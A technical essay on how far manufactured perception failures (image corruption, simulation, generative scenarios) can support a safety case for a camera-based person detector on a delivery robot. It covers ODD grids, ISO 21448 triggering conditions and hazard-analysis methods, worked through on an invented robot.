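# How far synthetic and simulated perception failures can support a robot safety case

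## The claim to be supported and the terms it needs

Many robots that work among people rely on a vision system, a model that takes in camera images and reports which objects are in view and where. Because every vision system makes some mistakes, some developers run a second model beside it, called a failure predictor. The predictor flags inputs on which the vision system is likely to fail, so that the robot can take a safe action such as stopping. Serious failures in a well-developed robot are usually too rare to train or test a predictor on, so developers also produce failures on purpose. They corrupt images, or create difficult scenes with a simulator or a generative model.

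Suppose a predictor flags 95% of these manufactured failures. The decision to allow the robot on the street depends instead on the share of field failures (those that occur in real operation) that the predictor will flag. Nobody can measure that share well until the robot has operated for a long time, so the developer has to argue for it, usually by claiming that the manufactured set covers the failures the robot will meet.

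Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, show how far a failure predictor's performance can drop when the images change. They trained a predictor on a person detector's natural misses in everyday photographs, then used one fixed threshold to reject images the predictor scored as unsafe. Among the remaining images, the share of people the detector missed fell by 57% on everyday photographs, but by only 16% on images of rain, snow and fog. A predictor trained on manufactured failures instead of real ones faces the same change in conditions, as well as any difference between manufactured and real failures.

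### Predictors, fallbacks and manufactured failures

A perception failure is an output of the vision system that is wrong enough to matter for the robot's next action. Missing a person in the robot's path is a perception failure, but drawing a box slightly too wide around that person usually is not.

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early failure predictor on a drone that flew through dense forest using depth estimates from a single camera. On training flights, the drone also carried a stereo camera pair, whose depth measurements served as the truth. The team scored each image by how many candidate flight paths the single-camera system had judged correctly, and the predictor learned to forecast that score from the images alone. In flight, it gave every frame a number between 0 and 1. When the number exceeded 0.5, the drone dropped its plan and shifted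 position without rotating, for three seconds at a time, until the images became usable again. The team designed these manoeuvres by hand for a few known failure modes and thought it impossible to anticipate every condition a robot would meet.

Later predictors differ mainly in their inputs. *IVOA* (2019) describes an "introspection model" that uses raw sensor data and needs no knowledge of the vision system's internals, while Zimmermann and colleagues compare the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model. In either design, a flag is useful only if it triggers a fallback, the safe action the robot takes in response. For a slow ground robot, this is usually a controlled stop. An unflagged miss is a perception failure that the predictor does not flag, so no fallback follows.

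One way around the shortage of serious failures is to learn from lesser ones. The method in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) collects small errors in the place where the robot works, on the reasoning that they are far more common than catastrophic failures and that some catastrophes build up out of them. This helps less with a person who, in a certain light, simply never appears in the detector's output. To get failures of that sort in quantity, developers make them:

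- Image corruption takes a clean, labelled picture and adds blur, noise, compression or artificial weather.
- Simulation renders a scene from a model of the world, so that the true position of every object is available.
- Generative models produce or alter images, or write scenes for a simulator to run. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, have one language model write scenarios and a second criticise them. The simulator's results then steer the next round.

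The argument that connects such a set to the field belongs in a safety case, a structured body of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some regulations require a safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. Reviewers of a safety case look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient.

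Every claim in the case holds only within the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the robot is meant to operate, such as dry or wet pavements in daylight. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that enforcing the ODD is part of safety, because a vehicle without a driver must itself avoid operating outside its limits. A developer who excludes snow from the ODD therefore still needs evidence that the robot recognises snow and stops working in it.

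### From a condition in the world to harm

Most of the vocabulary for this kind of failure comes from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. SOTIF covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a camera and a detector both work as built but fail to pick out a person against a low sun. Hazards caused by faults, such as a failed camera circuit, fall under an older standard, ISO 26262.

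The standard describes a four-step sequence that ends in harm. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the scenario that activates a functional insufficiency. The insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can do. It results in hazardous behaviour, such as the robot driving on when it should stop. Harm follows if the scenario also puts someone in danger and nobody regains control in time.

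*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives an example of a specification gap. An automated car cannot predict what a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle will do. The gap is that the specification does not mention occluded areas, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian standing in one.

A recent accident involving a delivery robot shows the chain. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that the robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light at around 6 pm on 26 October 2026. A city bus braked sharply and struck it, and standing passengers fell. Tallinn Transport said up to nine people were injured. Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. If that account is right, those three factors together were the triggering condition, and the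 insufficiency was that the robot could not read the signal reliably when they were present. Entering on red was the hazardous behaviour. The harm also required a bus with standing passengers, which a test of the signal reader alone would not have included.

The risk from a missed obstacle also depends on how long the miss lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a detector can miss an obstacle in a single frame without risk, since the vehicle can brake a little harder a moment later. The same miss repeated through the whole approach can end in a collision. A predictor's score on separate images can therefore be misleading, because it rises when the predictor flags harmless misses and may not show that the dangerous, persistent misses went unflagged.

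An unflagged miss requires a weakness in both the detector and the predictor. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency, meaning that one element's weakness becomes hazardous only in combination with another's. Multiplying the probabilities of the two weaknesses assumes that they are independent. They may not be, because both models often work from the same camera image, and glare that hides a person may also hide what the predictor needs to flag the miss.

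### Known and unknown scenarios

SOTIF sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the scenarios lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) list the four resulting areas by number in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. The examples below are for a delivery robot.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a person on a dry pavement at noon, whom the detector finds in every test | Area 2: a person in front of a low sun, whom the detector misses in some tests |
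| Unknown | Area 4: a person on stilts, whom no developer thought of but the detector would find | Area 3: a person carrying a large mirror, whom no developer thought of and the detector would miss |

The work aims to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. Which area a scenario belongs to depends on the system as much as on the street, so a new version of the detector can move scenarios between areas even if the street stays the same.

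A manufactured set can contain only what someone knew of or what a generator happened to produce. Programmers write the image corruptions, and a simulator renders the objects, materials and weather that its builders gave it, so whole families of failure can be missing. For example, adding blur to images does not produce the failures caused by what is in the scene. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) train their monitor on blur, noise and similar damage in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, and they note that detectors also fail on undamaged images because of scene content.

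Generative models loosen the restriction. A language model may combine objects in a way that none of the engineers had considered, and if the simulated robot then crashes, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. But the model works from descriptions that people wrote, and Hodge and colleagues accept that the ODD specification may not capture every possible scenario. Finding new hazardous scenarios also doesn't show how many remain in area 3. Fifty could be most of what there was to discover or a tiny fraction of it.

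Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 papers on generating driving scenarios and compared them with ISO 21448. They found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place) but has no metric for how completely a set of scenarios represents the real world and no method for determining the size of the hazardous set.

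### An invented delivery robot

The robot in this example is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. It carries parcels along city pavements and has a camera-based person detector, a failure predictor that runs beside the detector, and a controlled stop as its fallback. It encounters a person in its path twice an hour on average. A miss means the detector fails to report this person for so long that the robot no longer has room to stop. The acceptance criterion is the highest rate of unflagged misses that the developer and its reviewers judge tolerable, set here at one per 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour.

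At two encounters an hour, the criterion allows one unflagged miss in 200,000 encounters, or 100,000 hours. If the predictor actually flags 95% of misses in the field, the robot can meet the criterion with a detector that misses one person in 10,000 encounters. If the predictor flags only 80%, the same detector leaves four unflagged misses per 100,000 hours, so a drop of fifteen percentage points quadruples the risk.

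Most published work on these questions is about road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers only series-production road vehicles, as does the working draft of its new edition, which ISO registered in July 2026. Developers of other robots can borrow the concepts, but their task differs in several ways.

Speed is the most obvious term the claim needs. Coco Robotics, which runs delivery robots in Chicago, gave their top speed as about 5 miles per hour in Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. At that speed, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops in about 1.3 metres. Detecting distant pedestrians who are only a few pixels high is therefore much less important for the robot than for a car. Detecting people so close to its low-mounted camera that only their legs are in view is more important, and road-driving test sets are unlikely to include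 many such cases.

A slow robot can also stop almost anywhere on a pavement without danger, whereas a car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard. Because stopping carries little risk for the robot, the developer can set the predictor to flag possible failures more readily. This advantage disappears on a road crossing, where a stationary robot may be in the path of a bus.

Fleets are also smaller, and there is less exposure data. Coco told FOX 32, according to Fox Business, that its robots had covered more than 1 million miles. A million miles at 5 miles per hour takes 200,000 hours. In that time, a fleet that exactly met the invented criterion would have about two unflagged misses, too few for a firm estimate of the rate. For cars, ISO suggests deriving an acceptance criterion from traffic statistics, and its bibliography lists British, German, American and European accident databases.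 Developers of pavement robots have little comparable data. The figures companies publish tend to measure service. For example, The Robot Report gives a 99.8% completion rate for Serve Robotics' robots, which does not measure how often they missed a person.

### Four parts of the coverage claim

"The manufactured set covers the field failures" is shorthand for several claims that need different evidence. In a safety case it is better to state them separately:

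1. The list of conditions is adequate. It includes the triggering conditions within the ODD that a competent search would find. Coverage, the share of the list that the test set contains, means little without this.
2. The made failures are faithful. Each affects the detector and the predictor as its real counterpart would, a property called fidelity.
3. The results are weighted by exposure, that is, by how often each condition occurs in operation.
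4. The remainder is bounded. The developer has an upper limit, with evidence, for the risk from failures of types that are not on the list.

Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

According to AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot*, a robot in Chicago drove into the glass wall of a bus shelter on 22 March 2026, and the company said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the wall. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) records a separate collision of the same kind by a Coco robot. The list for the invented robot might include rain, darkness, low sun and crowds but not glass, while its detector misses people who step out from behind a shelter, half hidden by reflections. Every failure in the test set could then be realistic and correctly weighted, yet none would involve a reflection. The developer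 might still have a valid bound on the remainder, but it would have to be large enough to cover failures at every bus shelter on the route. Omissions like this are hard to rule out because, as Wan (2025) observes in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, there is no mature method for finding triggering conditions systematically.

Fidelity can be poor even for a condition that the developer remembered to include. Suppose that the test includes rain at the right frequency, but the developer simulates it by drawing streaks across clean images. Real rain also leaves drops on the lens. The predictor learns to flag streaks and ignores drops, so its 95% in the test is weak evidence of how it will perform in real rain. Becker and colleagues measured a gap of this sort between synthetic and real damage. They scored how well their monitor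 separated degraded images from clean ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored about 97 with the strongest synthetic corruptions. With real heavy rain, snow and fog, it scored between 64 and 97, depending on the dataset, the weather and whether the training had included synthetic weather. Recognising degraded images is an easier task to define than predicting misses, yet the synthetic score was still a poor guide to some of the real scores.

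Exposure determines how much each condition should count in the average. Suppose the developer makes 100 failures for each of ten conditions. The predictor flags 99 of the 100 in nine of the conditions and 59 in low sun, or 95% overall. But the robot delivers mostly in the late afternoon, and half of its field misses happen in low sun. With low sun given half the weight, the predictor flags 79% and leaves 21% unflagged instead of 5%. The list of conditions was adequate and the failures were faithful, but the 95% average gave every condition the same weight because the developer had made the same number of failures for each. The right weights are hard to determine. *CUBICS* (2026) cites a survey of risk assessment for automated driving which found that many methods still do not handle uncertain or changing operating profiles, or unknown scenarios, well.

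The fourth claim concerns unknown scenarios. Even a good list will omit some failure types, and the total probability of all the types not yet seen is called the missing mass. Suppose that the listed conditions, faithfully reproduced and properly weighted, account for 0.8 unflagged misses per 100,000 hours. The criterion then leaves 0.2 per 100,000 hours for everything else, or one in 500,000 hours. The developer points to 1,000 hours of street trials in which no unlisted type of failure appeared. But if the true rate were one in 5,000 hours, a hundred times the allowance, a trial of that length would still have about a four in five chance of showing no such failure.

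## Listing the conditions under which perception can fail

A developer needs a list of conditions before claiming to have covered them. The ODD is the natural starting point, but a description such as "city pavements in normal weather" is too vague to produce a countable list. The developer has to divide the ODD into attributes, give each attribute a set of values, define the boundaries between those values, and state which conditions the ODD excludes. A search for triggering conditions then identifies which combinations of values are likely to make the detector or the predictor fail, and it often reveals attributes missing from the ODD.

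### Writing an ODD that gives a count

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats an operational domain as a set of tuples, each representing an operating condition with one value for every attribute. If attribute i has kᵢ values, the domain contains k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ conditions. This count works only when every attribute has discrete values. Rainfall in millimetres per hour can take any value in a range, which makes the set infinite, so the developer has to divide the range into classes before counting the conditions.

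Two standards for road vehicles provide ready-made attributes. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) is the British one, which the standards body BSI published as PAS 1883. The international one, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), drew on it. Both group the attributes into scenery (things that do not move), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). BSI withdrew the 2020 text in March 2025, and *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

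The 2020 text is still a convenient source of numerical boundaries. Light rain is below 2.5 mm/h, moderate rain is up to 7.6, heavy rain up to 50 and violent rain up to 100. Day means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux. The developer also gives the sun's height in degrees and its position relative to the vehicle. A rain limit has to include the time and area over which the rain is measured, because rain can vary within seconds and tens of metres.

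One of Khastgir's worked examples is close to the case of a delivery robot. The Capri project ran an off-road trial in Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, and its ODD allows shared space, wet surfaces and rain up to 10 mm/h, but not ice, potholes or loose surfaces. The rain limit is near the bottom of the heavy-rain class, so a test set labelled "heavy rain" could consist mostly of rain in which the vehicle was not supposed to operate.

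Under PAS 1883, a developer who names a high-level attribute has to comply with all its sub-attributes, including those the ODD definition does not mention. For example, an ODD that allows "daylight" also allows a sun ten degrees above the horizon and straight ahead.

The definition of an operational design domain (ODD) needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes a restrictive ODD, which contains only the conditions it lists, from a permissive one, which contains everything except the conditions it excludes. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) combines the two for farm machinery. An unmentioned attribute is outside the ODD, but once the definition mentions an attribute, all its unmentioned sub-attributes are inside.

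Suppose the delivery robot's ODD does not mention glass. Under a restrictive ODD, the robot must not pass a glass bus shelter, though it may be unable to detect one. A permissive ODD would allow it to pass the shelter even though nobody has tested it there. The restrictive ODD is the better default for a safety case because a reviewer can walk the route, find the shelter and see that the ODD does not allow it.

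ISO calls the real conditions at the deployment site the target operational domain, and warns that no practical definition of the operational design domain (ODD) will cover all of them. ISO 34503 therefore recommends testing outside the ODD as well as inside it, and requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to analyse coverage.

### What the road taxonomies leave out

PAS 1883 is a reasonable way to describe where a car may drive, but it leaves out conditions, any of which can make a person detector fail. It has five kinds of roundabout but no attribute for the state of the camera lens. It covers reflections only through mirages on the road surface and a remark about glare. It includes people as a type of traffic agent, but doesn't describe their clothing, their posture or what they are carrying.

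Later documents fill part of the gap. BSI's published scope for its new guide includes extra attributes for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. ISO 34503 covers conditions inside the vehicle in an annex, but the annex is informative, so a developer can comply with the standard without using it. PAS 1883 lets developers add their own attributes, but nothing in it would prompt them to add a dirty lens, and a test set could contain every attribute in the 2020 text without including any images taken through a muddy one.

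### The robot's grid

The invented delivery robot needs a short list focused on what its camera sees. The developer adapts lighting and rain from the standards and adds the three attributes that the standards omit or cover only briefly.

| Attribute | Values | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting (4) | Day; low sun; low ambient light; night | Low sun: an unobscured sun no more than 15° above the horizon and within 30° of the camera's direction. Otherwise above 2,000 lux, 1 to 2,000 lux, and below 1 lux |
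| Precipitation (4) | None, dry pavement; none, wet pavement; light or moderate rain; heavy rain | Moderate rain ends at 7.6 mm/h; the ODD ends at 20 mm/h |
| Lens state (3) | Clean; wet; dirty | Wet: any water on the glass. Dirty: dried mud, dust or grease |
| Background clutter (3) | Plain; busy; reflective | Busy: other people or street furniture behind or beside the person. Reflective: glass or polished metal there |
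| Person's appearance (5) | Ordinary adult; child; person using a wheelchair or walking aid; unusual outline; partly in view | Unusual outline: a poncho, a costume or a large load. If several apply, use the one latest in the list |

The grid has 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 720 combinations. Wet pavement is a value of precipitation because a separate wet-or-dry attribute would have created cells for rain on dry pavement, which never occurs. The rule for images that fit several values of an attribute is necessary because each image must belong to exactly one cell, and a child, for example, may also be half hidden.

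Snow, ice, hail, fog with visibility below 100 metres and rain above 20 mm/h are outside the ODD. Tests of whether the robot recognises these conditions and stops do not count towards the 720.

Some cells will be rare. Heavy rain with an unobscured low sun, for example, lasts only minutes, and the lens seldom stays clean in it. The developer should keep such cells and mark them as rare, because deleting them can raise coverage without adding any tests.

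### Boundaries from data

A developer with operating logs can also work in the other direction and derive the ODD from them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, published a method for this in January 2026. Every recorded condition becomes a point in a space with one axis per parameter. A bell-shaped function around each point gives other conditions an affinity between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. For N recorded points, the total affinity of a new condition x is

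α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two points each give a condition x an affinity of 0.5, their combined affinity is 0.75. The condition belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) if the combined affinity reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold using recorded conditions that it held back, and limits the share of them that it would wrongly exclude.

The team tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for its vertical component and 385,925 for its horizontal one. They already knew the true ODD, so they could check the result. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD were actually inside it. However, at a threshold chosen to exclude 10% of conditions like the recorded ones, the method correctly included only 59% of the test conditions inside the true vertical ODD and 46%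 of those inside the horizontal one. These shares were low because the recordings did not cover large parts of either ODD.

The method is much better than drawing the tightest convex boundary around the data. When the team held back a region that the ODD excluded, a convex boundary wrongly admitted 55% of its points. The new method admitted 4%, or about 0.6% once it had the region's points as examples of what to exclude.

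Christensen and colleagues say clearly that the result shows where the data are dense, not where the system is safe. A result based on logs from the delivery robot's summer trials would leave out the low winter sun but include any logged condition in which the robot repeatedly missed people. The method also takes numerical parameters, so the developer would have to find a way to measure dirt on a lens or how unusual a coat is. The method seems most useful here for checking the hand-written grid, since a logged condition that fits no cell indicates a missing attribute or value.

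### Small domains and generic obstacles

Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes in Micro-Operational Design Domains*, divide an operational design domain (ODD) into parts narrow enough to test thoroughly and replace the list of possible obstacles with plain cubes. Their example, from December 2025, simulates a shunting locomotive moving between two tracks in a Munich rail yard, in clear weather between 10 am and 2 pm. They tested seven cube sizes, with edges from 0 to 3 metres in half-metre steps, in each of eight arrangements of track and obstacle, for a total of 56 runs.

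The locomotive's lidar software detected cubes with edges up to almost 2 metres but failed on larger ones because its default settings did not group their points into one object. A list of real obstacles ordered by expected difficulty would probably have focused on small objects and missed this failure. The runs also showed that the locomotive stopped for obstacles on the neighbouring line because its digital map was too coarse, with only 27 points for 1.5 kilometres of track.

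Schäfer and Cichon suggest that using generic shapes could save developers from having to argue that their list of obstacles is complete. That is plausible for software that only detects whether something solid is in the way. The delivery robot's detector, however, has to recognise people by their appearance, and a cube does not represent a person wearing a coat, using a wheelchair or standing half hidden behind a bin. Cubes could test whether the robot stops for an obstacle of any kind, but they cannot replace the appearance attribute. The division into small parts does apply to the delivery robot. The developer can start with dry daylight and a clean lens, which is 15 of the 720 cells, and add further conditions only when the results for those cells are satisfactory.

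### Four ways to search for triggering conditions

The grid lists operating conditions but doesn't show which of them would make the detector miss a person. ISO 21448 requires developers to identify potential triggering conditions and provides a list of scenario factors to start from. Adee, Gansch and colleagues point out that the list is not exhaustive in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023). Developers can combine four kinds of analysis, which tend to find different conditions.

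**Backward from a hazardous output.** ISO 21448 includes this approach under the name of cause tree analysis. The analyst starts from "the detector does not report a person in the path until it is too late to stop" and asks how that could come about:

- The person's image never reaches the sensor, for instance because a parked van or mud on the lens blocks it.
- The image reaches the sensor with too little contrast.
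- The contrast is sufficient, but the detector does not recognise a person.
- The detector recognises the person, but later software discards the result, perhaps by merging two people who overlap.

The analyst repeats the question on each branch until the branch ends in a condition a tester could set up. The branch for too little contrast ends in darkness, glare and fog, and also in a grey coat in front of a grey wall. Every miss has to fall into one of the four main branches, so the top of the tree has no gaps. Further down, the tree may omit conditions the analyst doesn't know about.

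The developer can work forward from each component's weaknesses, asking where in the operational design domain (ODD) they would matter. A camera that handles only a limited range of brightness will have trouble with low sun and at the exits of underpasses. A camera at knee height collects splashes and captures mostly legs. If the detector's training photographs contain few wheelchairs, the list should include wheelchairs. It should also cover the predictor's weaknesses. For example, a predictor trained on blurred images may not react to a sharp image in which a person blends into a hedge.

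The resulting list depends heavily on the sensor and the setting. A companion paper, *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023), compares two cases. An expert might list steel bridges and tin cans as possible causes of false radar alarms on a motorway, but weather, exhaust gases and reflections for lidar position errors in a city. A list that a car maker drew up for radar is therefore a poor starting point for a robot with one camera.

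Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to make analysts consider deviations that nobody has yet seen. Analysts combine each parameter of a plant with guide words such as "more", "less" and "other than". Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the procedure to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023), Zendel describes how analysts model the system, divide it into locations such as light sources or objects, list the parameters of each location and choose the guide words. They then look for a meaning for every pair of guide word and parameter, and work out what hazard would follow.

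According to Zendel and colleagues, nine vision experts spent a year listing conditions under which perception can fail and produced more than 900 entries. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* gives a later count of over 1,000. One entry applies the guide word "where else" to the number of light sources. The experts interpreted this as lights in an unexpected arrangement, which would cause an algorithm that relies on the usual arrangement to fail.

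There is some evidence that the entries describe real difficulties. Zendel and colleagues marked the hazards in two popular datasets for stereo matching, which estimates depth from two cameras, and compared six algorithms. The algorithms did worse at the marked hazards than on average. This result does not show that the list is complete, and it comes from a different task than person detection. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022) describes how to choose guide words for a particular perception system and applies the method to part of a road vehicle.

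A small robot company cannot spare nine experts for a year, but it can go through the public checklist and give a reason for each entry it excludes. It can also apply the procedure to a few parameters of its own. For example, if the location is "light sources" and the parameter is "position", the guide word "where else" leads to light reflected up from wet paving.

**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** treats the robot as a controller that gives commands and receives feedback. The analyst looks for situations in which it would be unsafe to give a command, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon. Suppose the predictor flags glare and the robot stops, then drives on as soon as the flag clears. A passing cloud could clear the flag while the detector still misses the person, who is now a dark shape against a dark wall. The stop worked as intended, but the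 rule for ending it created a hazard that an analysis of the detector alone would not have found.

Adee and colleagues report that ISO 21448 recommends exploratory methods such as STPA when developers do not understand well enough how the system interacts with its surroundings. They add that, to their knowledge, STPA cannot quantify what it finds.

### One condition worked through: low sun on a wet pavement

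On the grid, a clear afternoon just after rain, with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon and straight ahead of the robot, counts as low sun, no rain and wet pavement. That combination covers 45 of the 720 cells, because lens state, clutter and the person's appearance can still vary.

When the sun is low, wet paving adds a bright patch to the camera image. A smooth film of water reflects about a third of the sunlight at this angle, and the reflection reaches the camera from 10 degrees below the horizon. If the robot's camera is 0.5 metres above the ground, the patch lies 0.5 / tan 10° ≈ 2.8 metres ahead. The robot's stopping distance is about 1.3 metres, so the patch covers the ground where the robot most needs to see a person's legs. For a car camera at a height of 1.3 metres, the patch would be more than 7 metres away.

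Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, separates the parts of ISO's causal chain that exist at design time from those that arise on the street. For this condition the chain runs as follows:

1. At design time, the camera has a limited range of brightness, and the detector has seen few people lit from behind and below. The predictor learned about glare from images with a bright disc in the sky.
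2. On the street, the sun and its reflection overload part of the image. The camera shortens its exposure, and a person standing beside the bright patch turns into a dark shape without visible legs.
3. The detector does not report the person, and the predictor does not flag the image. While the robot drives straight ahead, the sun and the patch stay in the same place in the image, so the miss can last for many frames.
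4. The robot drives on when it should stop, which is the hazardous behaviour.
5. Harm follows if the person does not step aside, perhaps because they are facing away or cannot move quickly.

Each step suggests something to check. Steps 1 and 2 show what a synthetic or simulated failure has to include. A picture of a dry scene with a lens flare pasted into the top lacks the light reflected from the ground, and so does a simulated scene in which wet paving is darker but not reflective.

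To find out whether low sun and wet paving together make the detector miss people more often, the developer can stage approaches with a volunteer in the worst position. Suppose the detector misses the volunteer in 1 of 200 approaches with low sun on dry paving, in none of 200 on wet paving under cloud, and in 14 of 200 with low sun on wet paving. Neither condition alone would have attracted much attention. These rates do not estimate the miss rate on the street, where people seldom stand in the worst position, but they are a good reason to keep the combination on the list.

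### Finding conditions in recorded data

All four analyses depend on what the analysts can think of. Adee and colleagues used recorded data to direct experts to scenes that their existing list did not explain. The data came from lidar sensors on a car, mostly on European motorways, and they studied cases where the detection software missed an object.

Two experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities given its causes. Its seven variables were weather, road condition, illumination, reflection, occlusion and truncation (an object being partly outside the field of view), leading to a miss. The team filled in the tables by counting cases in 80% of the data. For every object in the remaining 20%, they calculated a p-value, the share of counted cases with an outcome at least as improbable. They selected a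 scene for inspection if more than 5% of its objects had p-values of 0.05 or below.

The test picked out 3.7% of the scenes on average, few enough for people to look at. In the run that the experts examined for misses, they saw a possible new condition in 33 scenes and none in 29. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each. Five times they named cars on a trailer, a condition that people could easily have overlooked when brainstorming. In eight cases, the likely explanation was an error in the labels.

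The team then added three candidates to the network one at a time and repeated the test. If a candidate helps explain the misses, fewer scenes should look improbable.

| Added condition | Change in unexplained scenes | Experts' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density, as a cause of misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density, as a cause of occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Motorway or city | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
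| Vehicle parked, stopped or moving | +29.0% | Rejected |

The comparison of motorway and city was inconclusive because the data held 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from cities. Adee and colleagues did not test cars on trailers because nobody had labelled them. More basically, the method can only find conditions that the car drove through. The team also split the recordings at random, so a rare kind of scene may appear in both parts and no longer stand out. A drop in unexplained scenes does not establish a cause either, and the team accepts that a third factor could explain the apparent effect of traffic density.

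A simulator gets round the problem of hidden third factors, because the experimenter sets the condition directly. Neurohr, of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), did this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and presented the results as a preliminary implementation. A car with a front camera approaches a junction where a cyclist ignores its right of way. Neurohr drew 900 combinations of speeds, positions, parked cars and weather uniformly from set ranges. The outcome φ was the braking the car would need to avoid a collision, and the average causal effect of a triggering condition tc was

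ACE = E(φ | do(tc)) − E(φ | do(not tc)),

where "do" means that the experimenter imposes the condition instead of waiting for it to occur.

| Condition | Extra braking needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Parked cars block the view | 2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Low instead of high illumination | 0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| High instead of low precipitation | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

The blocked view thus raised the average braking from about 2.5 to about 4.5 m/s², which is a large difference for a driver behind. CARLA did not implement the effect of precipitation, so heavy rain could not make the camera perform worse, and Neurohr concluded that the simulation had failed in this respect. Without that remark, a reader could take the 0.99 for rain as proof that rain is harmless and remove it from the list. The other two effects are averages over ranges Neurohr chose, for one junction and one detector, so they show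 that a condition can matter but not how much it will matter elsewhere.

### The trace table

The product of all this work is a table that connects each condition to the reason for its place on the list and to the tests that represent it. A few rows for the delivery robot might look like this:

| Condition | Mechanism | Manufactured failures that stand for it | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
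| Low sun, wet pavement | Light from sky and ground overloads the camera, and the person loses contrast | Photographs on wetted paving at low sun; rendered scenes with reflective ground | Staged approaches, with dry and cloudy comparisons |
| Rain, wet lens | Drops bend the light and hide parts of the image | Water sprayed on the real lens; rendered drops that match it | The gap Becker and colleagues found between synthetic damage and real weather |
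| Person partly behind street furniture | Too little of the person reaches the camera | Rendered scenes with furniture at set distances | Neurohr's result for parked cars, in simulation |
| Busy pavement | People overlap, and software merges or drops them | Rendered crowds of rising density | The traffic-density result of Adee and colleagues, for lidar on motorways |
| Glass beside the person | Reflections break up the outline or add a second one | Photographs at shelters and shopfronts | Robots in Chicago hit shelter glass; nothing yet on missed people |
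| Poncho, costume or large load | The outline differs from the training images | Generated images; photographs of volunteers | None yet |

Reviewers should read the last column most carefully. Several of its entries come from cars or from other sensors, so they justify a test on the robot but cannot replace its result. "None yet" is an acceptable entry because it shows the developer where to look next. A row with no manufactured failures is more serious because the condition is listed but has no test.

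### How the list goes wrong

It helps to write the list before choosing the simulator, because developers are often tempted to take the attributes from the simulator's menu, which can bias the list towards what the tool offers. In Neurohr's study, CARLA's "heavy rain" setting did nothing to the camera in 900 runs, yet a developer who counted settings would have recorded rain as covered. Shortening a good list to suit a tool can introduce the same bias. *Our Annotaed Verison of CV HAZOP Checklist* marks some checklist entries as not applicable to the annotators' approach. That is sensible when planning one set of experiments, but in a safety case, an entry that the tool cannot produce has to stay on the list until the developer finds another way to test it or shows that it cannot occur in the ODD.

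Testers can easily miss interactions because they like to change one thing at a time. A developer who starts from dry daylight, a clean lens, a plain background and an ordinary adult can reach every other value in the grid with 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 14 changes. The resulting 15 combinations cover every value of every attribute but leave 705 combinations untested, including all 45 with low sun on a wet pavement. In the staged approaches above, this plan would have found the 1 miss in 200 but not the 14 in 200.

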